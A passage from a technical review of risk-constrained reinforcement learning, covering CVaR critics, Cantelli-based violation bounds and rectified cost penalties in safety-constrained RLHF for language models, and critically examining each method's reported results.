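where 1{e < 0} is 1 if the prediction was too high and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.9, an underestimate weighs nine times as much as an overestimate, so the prediction settles close to the cost that a tenth of outcomes exceed. Averaging the predictions for levels above 1 − α gives an estimate of CVaR, and the policy maximises reward minus λ times that estimate. Keswani and colleagues adjust λ using the CVaR of the actual costs of recent episodes, so that a critic that underestimates the tail can't relax the constraint.

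The Huber loss can make the critic give too little weight to a rare disaster, as clipped errors can in DQN. OQ-SAC predicts 16 quantiles, the highest at level 0.969, and averages the top four to estimate CVaR at α = 0.25. Suppose an action has a cost of 1,000 one time in 100 and 0 otherwise. Its true CVaR is 40. If the Huber threshold is 1 and the critic learns from these outcomes directly, its top four predictions settle at about 0.04, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.31. Their average is about 0.13, and it would be the same if the disaster had a cost of a million.

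In practice the bias may be smaller. OQ-SAC draws a quarter of each training batch from the tenth of stored steps with the highest costs, which gives rare costs more weight. The critic can also predict high costs in states where disaster has become likely. But a constraint on predicted CVaR can end up close to a constraint on an average of a few VaRs, the kind of robust measure that Cont and colleagues recommended.

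Keswani and colleagues prove that the error in CVaR is at most the critic's root-mean-square error across all quantiles divided by √α. The CVaR error can therefore be about three times the root-mean-square error at α = 0.1, and ten times at α = 0.01. The bound gives no reassurance if a rare disaster accounts for most of the quantile error, as in the example.

In tests on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a budget of 25, their method had the lowest average cost in seven. On PointGoal1 it averaged 17, with a return of 11. They also found that a smaller α lowered the average cost, as a stricter budget would, since CVaR is never below the average. But their main results give only average costs, so they don't show whether the CVaR constraint improved the tail.

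### Estimating rare violations

A constraint on a rare event also has to be enforced using very few examples of it. If a policy violates a limit in 2 per cent of episodes, a batch of 1,000 episodes contains about 20 violations, and the estimated probability of a violation has a standard error of about 22 per cent of the true probability. If violations occur in 0.02 per cent of episodes, the standard error is more than twice the true probability, and four out of five batches contain no violations.

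Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, work out how this affects three ways of enforcing P(cost > ℓ) ≤ ε, a limit on VaR. The variance of an indicator estimate, relative to the square of what it estimates, grows like 1/(pN), where p is the probability of a violation and N the number of episodes. For CVaR it grows like 1/(εN), because only the worst fraction ε of episodes contributes. Their own method, Canary, uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost over all episodes. Cantelli's inequality guarantees that the cost exceeds ℓ with probability at most ε if

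ℓ − μ ≥ σ × √(1/ε − 1).

With ε = 0.02, the limit must be at least seven standard deviations above the mean. Every episode with a non-zero cost contributes to this estimate, so the estimate's relative variance is about 1/(fN), where f is the share of such episodes. This variance doesn't grow as ε shrinks.

The target, VaR, disregards severity, but the Cantelli condition accounts for it because the variance depends on squared cost. The table gives the largest disaster that each constraint allows, with ℓ = 150 and ε = 0.02, for a policy that has zero cost except in a rare disaster.

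| Chance of disaster | VaR | CVaR | Cantelli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | any size | 300 | 212 |
| 1 in 1,000 | any size | 3,000 | 675 |
| 1 in 10,000 | any size | 30,000 | 2,140 |

A disaster that becomes a hundred times rarer may be a hundred times larger under CVaR, but only about ten times larger under Cantelli.

The stability claim depends on an assumption that excludes such disasters. Tangri and Calliess assume that, among episodes with a cost, the average fourth power of the cost is at most a fixed multiple of the square of the average squared cost. If ordinary episodes cost 10 and one in 10,000 costs 2,000, the disasters account for four-fifths of the average squared cost. But about nine in ten batches of 1,000 episodes contain no disasters, so Canary has the same shortage of data as the other methods.

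The experiments compared Canary with an indicator constraint and a CVaR constraint, both built on CPO, using 30 seeds and ε = 0.02. The cost is battery use in EcoAnt, time in hazards in PointGoal, and visits to icy tiles in IcyLake. A seed counts as safe if its violation probability, averaged over the second half of training, is at most 2 per cent.

| Task | Constraint | Violation probability | Safe seeds | Return |
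|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Indicator | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| PointGoal | Indicator | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| PointGoal | CVaR | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| IcyLake | Indicator | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| IcyLake | CVaR | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |

Canary had the lowest violation probability on every task and also the lowest return of the three methods. On PointGoal, the CVaR constraint was just as reliable and had a higher return. Part of Canary's advantage comes from having a stricter constraint than the other two, so the results don't isolate the benefit of a steadier estimate. The indicator constraint, the least strict, missed the target on all three tasks.

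A Gaussian model would have badly underestimated the chance of a violation in the same runs. The limit was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean cost in EcoAnt and 5.0 in PointGoal. A Gaussian would put the chance of exceeding it at roughly one in a billion and one in ten million, respectively, but the actual rates were about two million and 30,000 times as high. WCSAC relies on a Gaussian model, which may help explain its failure on Hopper. Tangri and Calliess report how often costs exceeded the limit but not by how much, so the Cantelli condition's additional control over the severity of violations remains untested.

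*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) penalises uncertainty about average cost instead of estimating the tail of the cost distribution. It trains five critics, each of which predicts average future cost from a different random selection of the data, and penalises actions for which the predictions differ. Such differences are a sign that the data cover a situation poorly. If the data contain enough examples of a gamble, the predictions converge on its average cost and the penalty disappears, however bad the worst outcome is. The penalty also multiplies λ, so it has no effect while the average cost is comfortably within the budget and λ is zero. On one task, Ant, λ was positive in only 0.1 per cent of the logged updates.

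Hou and colleagues compared seven methods on five tasks with five seeds each, for 175 runs. The cost was a small charge for each action plus a fixed spike whenever the size of the robot's observations passed a threshold. In 18 of the runs, the final policy met the budget on average but exceeded it in the tail. This measures the gap between average and tail cost more directly than Tetteh and Fleming's main table, where most policies had already failed on the average, and it suggests that the gap occurs in some runs but not all.

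No other method had both a higher mean return and a lower mean CVaR than BCPPO on any task, but in most comparisons one method had the higher return and the other had the lower CVaR. On Push1, BCPPO had the highest return and the lowest CVaR. On Hopper, PPO-Lagrangian earned a return of 3,498 with a CVaR of 0.099, compared with 773 and 0.013 for BCPPO. On Goal1, a method that gives extra weight to the worst sampled episodes had almost the same return as BCPPO and a CVaR of 0.053, compared with 0.173 for BCPPO. Removing the disagreement penalty had mixed effects across the three tasks tested.

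Their CVaR averages the worst 5 per cent of only 20 episodes, which is a single episode, and a sample that small would usually miss a disaster that occurs in 1 per cent of episodes. The spike also has a fixed size, so even a sample that included a disaster could not show whether a method makes the worst outcomes more severe.

### Safe answers that offset unsafe ones

Researchers have applied the same framework to language models. A cost model scores each answer for harm, and training maximises helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a limit. Safe RLHF does this with a Lagrange multiplier, and several later methods build on it. In its cost model, a score of zero or less means the answer is safe.

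Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, object to constraining average cost because costs can be negative, so very safe answers can offset unsafe ones. They call this safety compensation. If a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5 and the constraint is satisfied, although the second answer is unsafe. The problem is worse than in robotics, where costs are never negative, so a harmless episode can lower the average but can't cancel the cost of a harmful one.

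RePO replaces each cost C with max(C, 0) before averaging. The two answers then have an average cost of 2.5, and the average is zero only if every answer is safe. The penalty grows linearly above zero and has no cap of its own. Its weight λ starts low, increases with the average violation up to a fixed maximum, and never falls. For unsafe answers, the program divides the whole objective by 1 + λ, so a very large λ makes training ignore helpfulness on those answers but doesn't produce ever larger updates.

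Peng and colleagues first trained a model whose average cost was already within the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. The average constraint did not improve safety further, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers. They then compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains for helpfulness and safety in separate steps. For each language model, the first two columns come from the cost model, and the third comes from GPT-4's safety judgments on a different set of prompts.

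| Method | Alpaca-7B: average cost | Safe answers | Safe according to GPT-4 | Llama3.2-3B: average cost | Safe answers | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

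On Alpaca-7B, RePO and Safe RLHF had similar average costs, but Safe RLHF produced more than twice as many unsafe answers (9.4 per cent compared with 3.9). This is good evidence for the argument about compensation. However, the models are small by current standards. The first two columns also come from the same cost model that guided training, which may be why GPT-4 gives much lower figures. None of the columns shows how harmful the remaining unsafe answers were, although RePO's linear penalty takes severity into account.

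Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also use a rectified penalty, but they rectify after averaging. They maximise

average reward − λ × max(average cost − d, 0),

with a fixed λ. Applied to costs of −10 and 5 with d = 0, this penalty would be zero, compared with 2.5 under RePO. Pandit and colleagues state openly that they enforce safety in expectation and not for each answer, because a constraint on every possible answer would make optimisation brittle.

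The cost model scores every answer from 0 to 1, so costs can't be negative. It was trained on 2,500 prompts and answers that people had labelled safe or unsafe, so its score is in effect a probability that the answer is unsafe. The score saturates as an answer becomes more clearly unsafe. A guide to picking a lock and a guide to making a weapon can both score close to 1, so replacing one with the other would hardly change the penalty.

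The certificate in the title is a bound on the average violation. If rewards lie between 0 and R, no policy can beat the constrained optimum by more than R in reward, so a policy can have a higher penalised score only if λ times its violation is at most R. Setting λ = R/ε therefore keeps the violation within ε, which requires λ = 1,000 when R = 10 and ε = 0.01. In their experiments, Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate λ by trial, without calculating R, so the theorem can't be used to work out how small the violation is. Even with no violation, an average limit of 0.05 would permit 5 per cent of answers to have a score of 1.

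On 1,172 prompts, human judges found the answer from Pandit and colleagues' model less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 677 cases and more harmful in 455, with 40 ties. Against SACPO the result was much closer, 554 to 509. On 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, 106 of the new model's answers were safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's, although the new cost model did the scoring. Experts separately checked 898 answers that this cost model had passed and judged 56 unsafe. The new model differs from Safe RLHF in both its cost model and its penalty, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the penalty contributed.

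*Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) targets rare, severe harm. (This is Lijun Zhang's group, not the one that tested Rényi penalties.) Its method, RSA, uses nested risk measures, which apply CVaR or entropic risk at every token instead of once to the whole answer. Suppose a disaster with a cost of 100 requires two unlikely turns in the text, each with a probability of 0.1. The average cost is 1, and the CVaR of the whole answer at α = 0.1 is 10. A nested CVaR assigns 100 to the state after the first turn, because the worst tenth of what can follow is the disaster. It assigns 100 to the start for the same reason. Nesting therefore gives far more weight to harms that build up over several steps.

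RSA's loss measures harm less directly than this description suggests. RSA starts from a model already trained for helpfulness and adapts the DPO loss to labels of which answer in a pair is less harmful. An extra term applies the risk measure to the log-ratio between the probabilities that the model being trained and the starting model give each possible next token. With a plain average instead of a risk measure, that term would use the forward KL divergence. The risk measure therefore emphasises the tail of changes in token probabilities. Information about harm comes only from the labels, and a single label doesn't record whether the worse answer was slightly rude or catastrophic.

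One test used R-Judge, a benchmark of 569 conversations that tests whether a model recognises unsafe behaviour. Under attacks that inject misleading instructions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct originally flagged 64 per cent of the unsafe conversations and correctly passed 40 per cent of the safe ones. After training with SACPO the figures were 83 and 23 per cent, and after RSA with CVaR they were 81 and 49 per cent. RSA with entropic risk flagged 91 per cent of the unsafe conversations but passed only 31 per cent of the safe ones. These are clear gains in detecting unsafe behaviour, but the benchmark does not measure whether the model itself behaves safely.

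Zhang and colleagues tested the model's own answers with 83 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies and had another language model, DeepSeek-R1, score the results. RSA's average scores were competitive in every category of harm, and its scores varied less than those of the other methods. They conclude that RSA suppresses rare but severe harm. The lower variation is consistent with that conclusion, but they did not measure the tail itself, and 83 prompts are too few to reveal a catastrophic answer that a model gives once in 1,000 times.
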